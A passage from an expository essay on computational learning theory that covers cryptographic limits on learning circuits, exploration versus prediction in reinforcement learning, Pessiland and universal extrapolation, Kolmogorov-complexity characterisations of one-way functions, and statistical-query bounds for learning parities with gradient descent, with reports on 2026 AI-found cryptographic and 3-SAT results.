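| All circuits of polynomial size | One-way functions exist | Random examples or membership queries |
| Majority circuits with five layers | Factoring Blum integers is hard | Random examples or membership queries |
| Formulas and finite automata of polynomial size | Finding cube roots modulo N is hard | Random examples |
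| Intersections of n^c half-spaces, for any constant c above 0 | Finding unusually short vectors in lattices is hard | Random examples |
| DNF formulas with slightly more than log n terms, and intersections of as many half-spaces | Refuting random SAT formulas is hard | Random examples |
| Functions that depend on about log n of the n input bits | Certain combinatorial problems are hard on typical instances | Random examples |

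A half-space is a rule that checks whether a weighted sum of its inputs, with fixed weights, exceeds a threshold. Efficient methods can learn a single half-space. An intersection of half-spaces outputs 1 only if several such checks all succeed, and functions of this kind can already perform the decryption step of a cipher.

The cipher, designed by Oded Regev, uses lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Breaking it would mean finding the shortest step between two grid points in a lattice where one direction has a much shorter step than all the others. Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov showed that decryption consists of checking several conditions on the input bits and the products of pairs of bits. If we include those products in the input, each condition becomes a half-space. The learner could have calculated the products itself, as with the precomputed powers.

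An intersection of half-spaces can be written as a small neural network with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit checks whether the input lies in one half-space, and the output unit checks whether it lies in all of them. Such networks are therefore hard to learn under the same two assumptions as intersections of half-spaces. Sitan Chen and colleagues proved in 2022 that networks with two hidden layers can be hard to learn even when the inputs follow a bell curve. Their proof assumes that "learning with rounding", a problem closely related to lattices, is hard.

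The last row of the table concerns rules that depend on only a small fraction of their input bits. Suppose a rule depends on ten bits out of 1,000. About 77,000 examples are enough to learn it to within 1 per cent error with 99 per cent confidence. But there are about 2.6 × 10^23 sets of ten bits, and testing them all at a billion a second would take about eight million years. Faster methods exist, but on random examples even the best known takes time of order n to a power proportional to the number of relevant bits, where n is the total number of input bits.

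Membership queries make this task easy, giving a learner that can choose its inputs a large advantage over one that only observes examples. The learner takes two inputs with different labels, flips half of the differing bits in one of them, and asks for the new label. That label must differ from the label of one of the original two inputs, so the learner keeps that pair and repeats. After about ten questions, the two inputs differ in a single bit, which must be one of the ten that matter. The learner can find the others in a similar way, and then needs about 1,000 more questions to learn the whole rule.

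The results based on SAT come from Amit Daniely and colleagues. A random SAT formula with many more conditions than variables almost certainly has no solution. Refuting such formulas means efficiently distinguishing them from formulas that have a solution, which seems hard. The proofs convert a formula into a labelled sample. If the formula has a solution, some simple rule fits the labels, and if the formula is random, the labels behave like coin tosses. A learner would predict new labels well only in the first case, so Valiant's test would distinguish formulas with a solution from random ones.

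The first version of this work, in 2014, needed a stronger assumption that covered many kinds of condition besides those in SAT. Sarah Allen, Ryan O'Donnell and David Witmer soon disproved that assumption with an efficient refutation method. In 2016, Daniely and Shai Shalev-Shwartz recovered much of the result from the weaker assumption about ordinary SAT. Daniely and Gal Vardi later used a slightly different assumption to extend it to any number of terms or half-spaces that keeps growing with n, however slowly. These results are impressively close to the boundary, but their assumptions are newer than those about factoring, so researchers have had less time to refute them.

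Even when a class of functions is hard to learn in this sense, some methods can be much faster than exhaustive search. The fastest known learner for polynomial-size DNF formulas takes time of about 2^(n^(1/3)), ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent, which is far below 2^n. If the inputs are uniformly random, the time falls to about n^(log n). If the learner can also make membership queries, Jeffrey Jackson's 1997 algorithm runs in polynomial time. The DNF hardness results assume that the learner must handle every distribution of inputs using random examples alone, whereas Valiant's result for general circuits holds even with uniformly random inputs and membership queries.

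### Exploring can be harder than predicting

In all of these problems, the learner predicts labels. An agent must also choose actions, which determine what data it gets. *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2024) asks whether reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from the results of its own actions, can be harder than the prediction problems it involves. The paper argues that this comparison is more informative than another proof that prediction is hard, because neural networks often predict very well in practice.

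Their environments have a small number of hidden states. The agent sees only observations, such as images, and an unknown decoding function maps each observation to its state. The agent needs relatively few attempts, a number polynomial in the size of the hidden system and the logarithm of the number of possible decoding functions. However, the running time of general methods grows with the number of decoding functions, not with its logarithm. If the decoding functions are neural networks with n units, that number is exponential in n, so these methods amount to something like an exhaustive search.

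In the prediction task, the learner receives observations with noisy labels that depend only on the hidden state, and must predict the average label of a new observation. In the exploration task, the agent must find a set of strategies that together reach every reachable state. Exploration looks harder because the agent isn't told which state it was in, so it isn't clear what it should try to predict.

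Golowich and colleagues prove that exploration can be harder than prediction, under an assumption about a problem called learning parity with noise. In this problem, each label records whether the number of ones among a secret set of input bits is odd, but the label is wrong with probability ½ − δ. They assume that as δ shrinks and the noise approaches pure chance, the time needed to learn the secret grows faster than any power of 1/δ. In their construction, an algorithm for the low-noise problem is enough for prediction, but a fast exploration algorithm could be used to solve the high-noise problem faster than they assume is possible.

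As a result, for any constant C there are environments where exploration takes longer than prediction by a factor of at least

(H · A · S · log|Φ|)^C,

where H is the number of steps in an episode, A the number of actions, S the number of hidden states and |Φ| the number of possible decoding functions. If the product in brackets is 40,000 and C is 3, the factor is 6.4 × 10^13.

A second theorem covers agents that pursue a reward. It uses pseudorandom permutations, which are keyed functions that shuffle their inputs in a random-looking way. Even if the agent could call a subroutine that instantly solved the prediction problem, no efficient algorithm would find good strategies in every environment of this kind.

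These environments are artificial, and Golowich and colleagues point out several natural special cases where good prediction is enough. The exploration theorem also only requires prediction to be easy on data that could come from the environments. Still, the proofs are a reason not to assume that an efficient predictor would automatically give us an efficient agent.

### Why the proofs need assumptions

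All of these results depend on unproved assumptions. For a class as broad as polynomial-size circuits, an unconditional proof that learning is hard would also prove P ≠ NP, which nobody has done. If P equalled NP, a computer could quickly find a small circuit that fits the sample, so it could learn even pseudorandom functions efficiently.

A proof of P ≠ NP would probably not be enough for these cryptographic arguments, which need problems that are hard for typical keys. Goldberg and colleagues note that nobody knows whether even hardness on typical inputs would support secure cryptography. If one-way functions do not exist, some very general kinds of learning can be done efficiently.

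The main evidence for the assumptions is that capable people have tried and failed to break them. AI systems have recently been used to look for attacks too. Fluri and colleagues gave five models 49 schemes with known practical attacks, and the models broke between 65 and 86 per cent of them. Two models also found the same previously unknown attack on SpoC, a cipher that had been a candidate for a US standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that one of the company's models improved the attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a shortened version of AES, without affecting any system in use.

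### The lattice results of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a new quantum algorithm, found by a Claude model, for certain lattice problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers formed that month, assessed the work. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) distinguishes structured lattices, whose algebraic patterns make ciphers more efficient, from unstructured ones. The algorithm attacks some structured lattices in quasi-polynomial time, n^(O(log n)), where n measures the size of each structured component and the number of components stays fixed. This grows much more slowly than the exponential time that the best earlier attacks needed.

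The practical threat is small for now. The US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA use components of size 256. If the running time were exactly n^(log₂ n), the attack would take 2^64 steps, which might be within reach. But the constant hidden in the O multiplies the exponent, and CIRG estimates that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations even against the weakest versions of the standards. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the advantage appears only for extremely large components. CIRG expects improvements to the attack but recommends continuing to adopt the standards. NIST (2026), which issues the standards, stated on 3 December that it remained confident in their security.

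None of the learning results in the table is affected. Only the result for n^c half-spaces relies on lattices, and the ciphers it uses, Regev's, are based on unstructured lattices. Anthropic reported no improved attack on unstructured lattices, quantum or classical, and CIRG thinks other findings released at the same time strengthen the case for them.

Even a learning result that relied on structured lattices would still formally hold. A running time such as n^(log n) eventually exceeds every polynomial, so the new algorithm doesn't contradict the assumption that no polynomial-time method exists. It does contradict stronger assumptions, for example that quantum attacks must take exponential time.

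Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could factor integers in polynomial time, which weakened the results based on factoring and cube roots. The proofs for majority circuits, formulas and automata therefore apply only to learners that run on ordinary computers.

### The undisclosed weaknesses

A second set of discoveries is harder to assess because the details are secret. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at both companies had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement does not name the algorithms, but it says the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect the new standards.

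Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collects the unconfirmed reports. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256, a widely used elliptic-curve cipher component, was broken in cryptographers' technical sense. The chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare advised people to assume that RSA was affected too. However, Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that guidance from the US National Security Agency still allows 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap, which would be strange if factoring had become easy.

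None of the learning results in the table relies on elliptic curves. A polynomial-time method for factoring typical large numbers on an ordinary computer would matter much more, because it would remove the basis of the proofs for five-layer majority circuits, formulas and automata. A slower method could still break keys of today's size without affecting these proofs, which assume only that the running time of factoring grows faster than every polynomial. The lattice algorithm has roughly the opposite effect.

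Most of the conclusions would also hold if factoring turned out to be easy. Majority circuits and formulas can both compute intersections of half-spaces, so the lattice assumption implies that both classes are hard to learn from random examples. The result for general circuits requires only that some one-way function exists, and there are many unrelated candidates.

### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

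The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 2026 does affect learning theory. The hypothesis was that solving 3-SAT, a version of SAT in which each condition has at most three alternatives, takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above 0, where n is the number of variables. In late October, OpenAI and Anthropic each released an algorithm that refutes it. Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that eventually falls below every fixed fraction of n, with a proof in the computer-checked language Lean.

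Blanc, Koch and colleagues used the hypothesis to prove the strongest version of their trade-off between data and time, in which a learner with too few examples needs exponential time. With the new algorithms, such a learner can solve the underlying SAT formula faster. The basic version still stands because it assumes only that NP ≠ RP. Servedio also lists a 2023 lower bound that now needs a new proof; it applies to learners that must output a DNF formula. The results based on random SAT formulas are unaffected, because they assume only that no polynomial-time algorithm can refute such formulas, and the new algorithms are slower than polynomial time.

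The refutation does not help anyone solve SAT problems today. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the parameters in OpenAI's paper that even the better of its two algorithms is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. No computer could store an input that large.

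## The conditions under which universal learning would be efficient

If one-way functions exist, no efficient learner can learn every small circuit. Nobody has proved that they exist, so universal learning could still be efficient. P = NP would make it so, as would some weaker conditions, most of which concern how hard it is to measure how far a string can be compressed.

### If P equalled NP

Suppose an unknown circuit with 100 inputs and 1,000 gates labels the examples. Specifying a gate's type and its two input signals takes about 22 bits, so describing the whole circuit takes about 22,000 bits. By the Occam bound, 1.5 million random examples are enough for 1 per cent error and 99 per cent confidence, provided the learner can find a circuit of this size that fits them all. Trying all 2^22,000 descriptions is infeasible, but a computer can quickly check whether a given circuit fits, so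 deciding whether any circuit of this size fits the examples is a problem in NP.

If P = NP, some fast algorithm answers that question, and about 22,000 similar questions would be enough to find the circuit, one for each bit of its description. We would first ask whether any circuit that fits has a description starting with 0. If so, we would keep the 0, and if not, the first bit must be 1. We would then find each remaining bit the same way, keeping the bits already found. The method works for circuits of any polynomial size, so every class of such circuits would be learnable in polynomial time.

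The 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 don't offer a similar shortcut. The natural SAT encoding of the question has a variable for the value of each gate on each example, about 1.5 billion in total. An algorithm that takes 2^(cn) steps on n variables would be faster than trying every circuit only if c were below about 1/70,000.

Efficient learning also requires less than P = NP. By an argument due to Andrew Yao, it is enough to be able to distinguish a small circuit's labels from coin tosses. Suppose that, on samples of 1,000 examples, some test accepts a circuit's labels 10 percentage points more often than it accepts coin tosses. If we replace the circuit's labels with coin tosses one at a time, the acceptance rate falls by 10 points over the 1,000 replacements, so at some positions the test must accept the true label more often than a random one. To predict a label at such a position, we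 can guess it, run the test, and change the guess if the test rejects. This is right at least 50.005 per cent of the time on average. Boosting, a standard way of combining many rules that are slightly better than chance, can then produce an accurate one.

By Valiant's argument, a learner also gives us such a test. As Goldberg and colleagues explain, Rahul Ilango, Bruno Loff and Igor Oliveira proved in 2020 that small circuits can be learned in polynomial time from examples with uniformly random inputs if and only if an efficient test of this kind exists.

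### Heuristica and Pessiland

In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds we might live in, depending on how hard NP problems are. In one of them, P = NP for practical purposes, and in two others, one-way functions exist. Only the two worlds in between matter here.

In Heuristica, P ≠ NP, but for every NP problem and every efficient way of generating instances, a fast algorithm solves almost all the instances generated. Hard instances exist, but nobody is likely to find one quickly.

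In Pessiland, some NP problems are hard on typical instances, yet there are no one-way functions. In our world, multiplying two large primes seems to give us a hard problem whose answer we already know. People in Pessiland can generate hard problems quickly, but not together with their answers, so the problems are useless for cryptography. Impagliazzo called this world Pessiland because it has neither good algorithms nor secure ciphers.

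Nobody has ruled out either world. *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2026, revised in June) still describes it as a long-standing open question whether one-way functions must exist if NP is hard on average.

### Five learning tasks

Goldberg and colleagues rank five tasks from most to least demanding. They call the tasks "learning paradises" because each would require abilities far beyond those of any known algorithm.

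| Task | What the learner sees | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence prediction | The start of a sequence that an unknown randomised program prints | Continue it with nearly the right probabilities, at almost every position |
| Distribution learning | Independent samples from an unknown randomised program | Output a program whose samples have nearly the same distribution |
| Agnostic learning | Inputs with labels that need not follow any rule | Find a rule nearly as accurate as the best circuit of a given size |
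| PAC learning | Inputs with labels from an unknown circuit, plus answers to membership queries | Find a rule that is almost always right |
| Weak prediction on average | Inputs with labels from a circuit that an efficient process picked at random | Predict new labels slightly better than guessing |

In every case the learner must run in polynomial time, and an efficient random process generates the inputs. The restriction on inputs makes this setting more lenient than ordinary PAC learning, which allows any distribution of inputs.

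A sequence predictor can learn distributions because independent samples can be joined into a sequence. If the source program has s bits, a program that runs it m times needs only about log m more. The correct prediction at every position is the source's distribution. The learner can therefore build a stretch of the samples into the predictor and output the result as its model, which produces a new sample each time it runs.

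Getting from distribution learning to agnostic learning is harder. The learner treats each input and its label as one item, and obtains a program that generates similar pairs. To label a particular input, it has to run this program backwards, by finding coin tosses that would make the program generate that input and taking the label generated with it. If one-way functions exist, this might be impossible to do efficiently. But we could use an efficient distribution learner to break every pseudorandom function, so if such a learner exists, one-way functions do not, and the program can be run backwards efficiently. A majority vote over the labels from many backward runs then gives a rule close to the best possible.

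PAC learning is the special case of agnostic learning in which the best circuit makes no mistakes, so an agnostic learner can do it without using the membership queries.

Getting from PAC learning to weak prediction requires a proof, because only the PAC learner can make queries. An efficient PAC learner would break pseudorandom functions, so secure pseudorandom generators could not exist either. In 1993, Avrim Blum, Merrick Furst, Michael Kearns and Richard Lipton applied this to a generator whose random seed picks a circuit and a list of inputs, and whose output is the list followed by the circuit's labels. If picking the circuit takes 500 coin tosses and the list has 1,000 inputs, the output is 500 bits longer than the seed. Since no generator would be secure, some efficient test would distinguish this output from random bits, and Yao's argument turns the test into a predictor that needs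 only random examples.

Even weak prediction on average is impossible if one-way functions exist, because a pseudorandom function with a random key is a circuit that an efficient process has picked at random. An algorithm for any of the other four tasks would give us one for this task, so they are also impossible under the same assumption.

### How far the converses go

For weak prediction on average, the implication also runs the other way. Blum and colleagues need only the absence of one-way functions, so the task is feasible exactly when there are none. (Strictly, this and the next equivalence concern functions that are secure at infinitely many input lengths, though perhaps not at all of them.)

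Hirahara and Nanashima (2023), in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, extended the result to more ambitious tasks. In 1990 Impagliazzo and Levin had proposed "universal extrapolation", a method for continuing efficiently generated sequences that would work if there were no one-way functions. They left out the details, which Hirahara and Nanashima supplied. The 2023 paper proves that the absence of one-way functions is equivalent to the feasibility of each of these tasks:

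- learning a distribution, if an efficient process picked the source at random
- agnostic learning, if an efficient process picked the source of the labelled examples at random
- observing two people who share a random secret, and learning to imitate one of them convincingly
- predicting a randomly picked circuit slightly better than guessing, with membership queries and uniformly random inputs.

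As a result, if we could do the last of these, we could also learn accurately on average from random examples alone, without knowing how the inputs were distributed.

Moni Naor and Guy Rothblum introduced the imitation task in 2006, but their learner had to be given the program that the two people were following. The new learner works without it and needs less data. With a 1,000-bit secret and both error parameters at 0.1, it must observe about a million messages, compared with about a billion for the earlier learner, ignoring constants.

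Hirahara and Nanashima call Pessiland "a wonderland for machine learning", which is fair as long as the source is typical. Their guarantee would cover something like human language only if language counts as a typical product of an efficient random process, and we can't determine that from the theorem.

The first four tasks in the table are stricter because the learner must succeed for every program or circuit. Solving any of them efficiently would also break a weaker kind of cryptography, called auxiliary-input cryptography. It uses a family of functions, one for each public string, and each efficient attack need only fail on some of the strings, which might be very hard to find. Pessiland has no ordinary one-way functions but could still have auxiliary-input ones, in which case weak prediction on average would be feasible and the other four tasks would not. In October 2026 Goldberg and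 colleagues still listed the exact relationship between the five tasks and the standard assumptions as future work.

All five tasks would be feasible in Heuristica. If NP is easy on average, a computer can estimate the time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of any string, even in the worst case, and these estimates are enough for sequence prediction.

### Solomonoff induction with a time limit

The assumption is that an efficient randomised algorithm can take any n-bit string x and any time limit t, and return a number between K(x) and K^t(x) + O(log n). The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x, and K^t(x) is the length of the shortest program that does so within t steps. If the shortest program for x takes more than t steps, the algorithm may return its length, the length of the shortest program that finishes in time, or anything in between.

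Such an algorithm would break pseudorandom generators. If a generator turns a 128-bit key into a million bits, a fast program of perhaps a few thousand bits can produce its output, so the estimate would be low. For a million coin tosses, the estimate would almost certainly be close to a million.

*Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2025) proved that, under this assumption, one efficient algorithm can predict the output of every short, fast program. The algorithm uses a version of Solomonoff's prior that allows each program only t steps. To predict, it has to sample strings that begin with the data seen so far, which universal extrapolation does by finding random programs that print those data.

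But the time this takes grows exponentially with the computational depth of the data. Depth is roughly how much longer the shortest fast description of the data is than the shortest description of any kind. A string of zeros has almost no depth because both descriptions are short, and a string of coin tosses has almost none because both are long. Now suppose a 1,000-bit string records the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions that would take a supercomputer centuries to answer. A slow 200-bit program might generate the questions and work out the answers, while any fast program has to store all 1,000 answers, so the string's depth is about 800 bits.

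An efficient random process rarely produces a deep string, which is why universal extrapolation works for typical sources. However, a source program of s bits could contain a deep string, and its output could then have a depth of about s. Extrapolating from the full history could then take around 2^s steps, which is no better than trying every program.

Hirahara and Nanashima avoid this by dividing the past into blocks. The earlier blocks serve as advice, which a random program may read without having to print it. The current block, up to the point of prediction, serves as context, and only programs that print it exactly count. If the 1,000 stored answers appear in every block, the first block is deep. The second is not deep once the first is available as advice, because a short program can copy the answers from it.

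In general, the blocks together add at most about s bits of depth, plus a term of order log t for each block. Suppose s is 1,000 bits and t is about a million, so that log t is 20. With 50 blocks, the average block adds 20 bits of depth from the source program and a small multiple of 20 from the log t term. The search is then exponential in log t, and therefore polynomial in t, whereas without the blocks it would be exponential in s.

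If the whole past were treated as advice, with no context, a fixed share of random programs would ignore the advice and print something else, even if the source had printed the same thing a million times. Requiring the programs to reproduce part of the recent past removes most of those programs.

The proof that the predictions are accurate follows the classical one, in which errors add up to a fixed total. Here the total error in a block is of order log t on average, so a longer block has a smaller error per prediction. For its predictions to be within ε of the right probabilities at all but a fraction δ of positions, a block needs about (log t)/(ε²δ) observations. If ε and δ are both 0.1, that is 20,000 observations in each of the 50 blocks, or a million in all. That million is about s/(ε²δ), which is the same as for Solomonoff's original method, up to constants.

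In the 2025 version, the running time grows like t^(1/δ), because some blocks are much deeper than average. A revised version, *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, makes the running time polynomial in t. According to Goldberg and colleagues, the known proof that the running time can be polynomial in all the parameters requires about n²s/(ε⁶δ⁵) observations of n bits each. In the example, with one-bit observations, that is 10^14 observations instead of a million. In October 2026, they listed as an open question whether a fully polynomial method could work with the smaller number.

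Hirahara and Nanashima also apply the method to decisions. Before each outcome, the learner picks one of a limited set of actions, and its loss depends on both the action and the outcome. Under the same assumption, an efficient learner can come close to the smallest possible expected loss in almost every round. This is much less than AIXI aims for, because the actions don't affect what happens next, so the learner never has to explore or plan.

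Even if the assumption is true, running time is another limitation, because it is polynomial in t, the source program's running time. If the only short program for some data were a detailed simulation of the physical world, predicting those data would take at least as long as running the simulation.

### Liu and Pass on the difficulty of measuring compressibility

Whether cryptography is possible also depends on how hard K^t is to compute. Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass proved in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) that one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is mildly hard to compute on average. Mildly hard means that, for some polynomial p, every efficient algorithm gets K^t wrong for at least a fraction 1/p(n) of n-bit strings once n is large enough. The theorem holds for every polynomial time limit t(n) that is at least (1 + ε)n for some constant ε > 0.

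An approximate answer is easy to compute for most strings. Fewer than one in 500 strings of 1,000 bits has a program at least ten bits shorter than itself, so an algorithm that always outputs 1,000 is nearly always close. The theorem concerns the rare exceptions. Liu and Pass show that if one-way functions exist, then for any constant d, every efficient algorithm is off by more than d log n on a noticeable share of strings of length n.

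The proof that hardness implies a one-way function uses a function that takes a number ℓ and a string of bits, runs the first ℓ bits as a program for t steps, and outputs ℓ together with the result. If we could invert this function, we could find K^t(x) by trying to invert it on (1, x), (2, x), (3, x) and so on. The first ℓ that succeeded would be the length of the shortest program for x. Every n-bit string has a program of about n bits, so no string is too rare an output of this function. An inverter that works on typical outputs would therefore give the right answer for nearly all strings.

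In the other direction, Liu and Pass start from a one-way function and build a pseudorandom generator, whose outputs all have short descriptions. Their generator adds only a few bits to its input, so its outputs are a noticeable share of all strings. A generator that turns 500 bits into 1,000 would not work, because its outputs make up at most one in 2^500 of all 1,000-bit strings. An algorithm for K^t could be wrong about every one of them and still be right about almost all strings.

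This theorem is close to the one on sequence prediction. An efficient algorithm that computes K^t for most random strings and reports failure on the rest would be enough to obtain the estimates needed to predict every source. An algorithm that may instead give wrong answers without warning would rule out one-way functions, but would guarantee prediction only for typical sources. Nobody knows how to turn the second kind of algorithm into the first.

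According to *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024), Liu and Pass later found an NP-complete problem with a similar property: one-way functions exist if and only if the problem is mildly hard on average. Proving that this problem can't be hard in the worst case but easy on average would be enough to base cryptography on the worst-case hardness of NP. A related question, which Goldberg and colleagues list as open, is whether an efficient way of computing K^t exactly would imply P = NP.

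### From a slightly faster learner to a much faster one

A learner that can't run in polynomial time might still save a worthwhile amount of work. If it can make membership queries, the crudest method is to ask for the label of each of the 2^n inputs. Igor Oliveira and Rahul Santhanam proved in 2017 that for many classes of circuits, if a learner slightly faster than this exists, then so does a far faster one.

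Their theorem covers any class at least as powerful as circuits of bounded depth with parity gates, which output whether the number of ones among their inputs is odd. Suppose that, for every fixed k, some learner for circuits with n input bits and n^k gates uses membership queries and uniformly random inputs, and runs faster than 2^n by a factor that grows faster than every polynomial. Then for every k and every ε above 0, another learner for these circuits takes time of order 2^(n^ε). For example, if the first learner takes 2^n/n^(log n) steps, it needs 2^924 steps instead of 2^1024 for 1,024 input bits. With ε at one half, the second learner would take about 2^32 steps, ignoring constants.

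Goldberg and colleagues explain the proof in two stages. The first turns the slow learner into a test for structure. Given the complete table of labels for some function, we run the learner, answer its queries from the table, and check whether its rule agrees with noticeably more than half of the table. If the function has a small circuit, the rule will agree that well. If the table is random, the rule almost certainly won't, because the learner has too little time to write down a rule as long as the table, and there are too few shorter rules to match more than a tiny share of all tables this closely.

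The second stage applies this test to smaller functions derived from f, the function we want to learn. Suppose f has 10,000 input bits and a circuit with 100 million gates. A construction by Noam Nisan and Avi Wigderson derives from f a family of functions with only 100 input bits. Each entry in their tables is f's label for some input, and these inputs are overlapping selections of bits from one random string. The new functions have circuits not much larger than f's, so the test can distinguish their tables from random ones, and Yao's argument turns the test into a predictor for f. The total time is exponential in 100 instead of 10,000.

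The slow learner must work on functions whose circuits are large relative to n, the number of input bits. A circuit of 100 million gates has n² gates when n is 10,000, but n⁴ when n is 100, so the theorem assumes a slow learner for circuits of n^k gates for every power k. Membership queries are necessary because the selections overlap, so predicting f on one input requires the labels of f on many related inputs.

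The theorem strengthens the case against answering yes to the strong form of the question. If cryptography makes learning a class take more than 2^(n^c) steps for some constant c above 0, then for circuits of some polynomial size, no learner can beat 2^n steps by more than roughly a polynomial factor. But n is the number of input bits, not the length of a program. Trying every circuit with n² gates would take far more than 2^n steps, so the theorem does not rule out large savings over that search.

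It also applies only to uniformly random inputs and learners that can make queries. Most real data come from other distributions and don't include answers to questions the learner chooses. In October 2026, Goldberg and colleagues listed as an open question whether anything similar holds for random examples alone.

The second stage has already produced one learner that doesn't depend on an unproved assumption. In 2016, Marco Carmosino, Russell Impagliazzo, Valentine Kabanets and Antonina Kolokolova showed that bounded-depth circuits with parity gates can be learned in quasi-polynomial time, using queries and uniformly random inputs. They used a test for structure that Alexander Razborov and Roman Smolensky had found in the 1980s while proving limits on what such circuits can compute.

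Their technique also led to an unconditional proof of hardness. In 2019 Oliveira considered a version of Levin complexity, program length plus the logarithm of running time, in which the program may toss coins. If an efficient randomised algorithm could compute it, polynomial-size circuits would be efficiently learnable. Such a learner would imply that some problem solvable in exponential time with coin tosses has no polynomial-size circuits. But every such problem reduces to computing this complexity, so the same algorithm would give all of them polynomial-size circuits, a contradiction. So no such algorithm exists, whether or not P = NP. The proof doesn't extend to K^t, because it relies on programs that may run for exponential time. The corresponding result for Levin's original measure was still open in October 2026.

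## Parity functions, gradient descent and the value of intermediate steps

Cryptographic proofs cover every efficient learner, but they depend on unproved assumptions. Theorists can prove without such assumptions that one common type of guided search does little better than trying every candidate. Their standard example is the parity function, which outputs 1 if the number of ones among a chosen set of input bits is odd, and 0 otherwise. The learner sees random inputs with their labels and has to work out which bits were chosen.

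Suppose a parity function depends on 10 of 100 input bits. There are about 1.7 × 10^13 ways to choose those bits, and every wrong choice gives the wrong label on half of all inputs. With 54 random examples, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that only the right choice fits. Parity therefore takes little data to learn, although people sometimes cite it as a function that takes too much, because flipping any relevant bit changes the label. The difficulty is in the search. Testing every choice at a billion a second would take about five hours in this case, and about 10^25 years for 20 relevant bits among 1,000.

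### Solving parity with algebra

If all the labels are correct, there is no need to search. Give each input bit an unknown, s₁, s₂ and so on, which is 1 if the bit counts and 0 if it doesn't. Each example is then an equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. With three input bits, suppose 110 has label 1, 011 has label 1 and 111 has label 0. The equations are

s₁ + s₂ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 1, s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0.

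Adding the first equation to the third gives s₃ = 1. The second then gives s₂ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1, so the first and third bits count.

This method is called Gaussian elimination. With 100 input bits, 110 random examples determine which bits count with a probability of at least 99.9 per cent, and solving the equations takes about a million steps. With 1,000 input bits, it takes about a billion steps, regardless of how many of the bits count.

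### Learning from averages alone

A statistical query learner sees averages rather than individual examples. It chooses a function of an input and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the function's average over all inputs to within some tolerance τ.

For parity, these averages give the learner almost no information. Suppose its guess has nine of the ten bits right and one wrong. The guess gives the wrong label whenever the wrong bit differs in value from the missing one, which happens on half of all inputs. A guess with no correct bits also fails on exactly half. The score therefore stays the same until all ten bits are right, as with the coupled fields in Silva's lower bound.

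Asking about functions other than parities hardly helps the learner. The correlation between two functions is the share of inputs on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. For any function the learner chooses, the squares of its correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1, so fewer than 1/τ² parities can have a correlation with it larger than τ. Zero is an acceptable answer for all the others, so a learner that receives zero can rule out only the parities whose correlation is larger than τ.

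With a tolerance of 0.01, each query rules out fewer than 10,000 of the 1.7 × 10^13 sets, so the learner may need about 1.7 billion queries. A finer tolerance reduces the number of queries, but estimating an average to within τ takes about 1/τ² examples. To cover every set with one query, the learner would need about 1.7 × 10^13 examples. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, give the general bound. To find k relevant bits among n, a learner that makes T queries needs

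T/τ² ≥ Ω(n^k),

where Ω(n^k) means at least a constant multiple of n^k when k is fixed. If any number of bits may count, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that the learner needs either exponentially many queries or an exponentially small tolerance.

### Gradient descent and statistical queries

Gradient descent trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its weights to reduce its error. It bases each adjustment on the average gradient over a batch of examples. With a large batch and limited numerical precision, this average is in effect the answer to a statistical query, so the lower bound applies whatever the network's design.

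Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, showed that whether gradient descent can learn more than statistical queries depends on batch size and gradient precision. Let b be the number of examples in a batch and ρ the precision of the gradients, on a scale where no gradient exceeds 1. If bρ² is large compared with the logarithm of the problem's size, gradient descent can learn nothing that statistical queries can't. But if bρ is below 1/8, gradient descent on a specially built network can emulate any learner that uses random examples. With gradients in multiples of 1/256, for instance, emulation works for batches of up to 31 examples, and gradient descent is no better than statistical queries once batches are well above 65,536. The theorems don't settle what happens between these ranges.

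The emulation extracts individual examples from the averages. The average answer to a yes-or-no question over b examples is a multiple of 1/b, so with fine enough precision the network can recover the exact count. It counts how many examples in a batch start with 0 and how many with 1, then chooses 0 or 1 at random in proportion to the counts. It repeats this for the next bit with a new batch, counting only the examples that match the bits chosen so far. Once only one example in a batch matches, the counts give its remaining bits. When it has collected enough examples, the network runs the original learning algorithm on them. Collecting 110 examples of 100 bits, with a 1 per cent chance of failure, takes about a million gradient steps, ignoring constants.

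Such a network can learn parity by Gaussian elimination. This is consistent with the lower bound, which covers only learners whose averages are too inaccurate to reveal single examples. But someone has to build Gaussian elimination into the network's design and starting weights, so gradient descent is only a roundabout way of running a known algorithm. One could instead build in Goldreich and Ron's universal learner, which runs every learning algorithm in parallel, but its exponential constant would remain. If one-way functions exist, emulation can't help with pseudorandom functions either, because they have no efficient learner to emulate.

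### Ordinary networks on small parities

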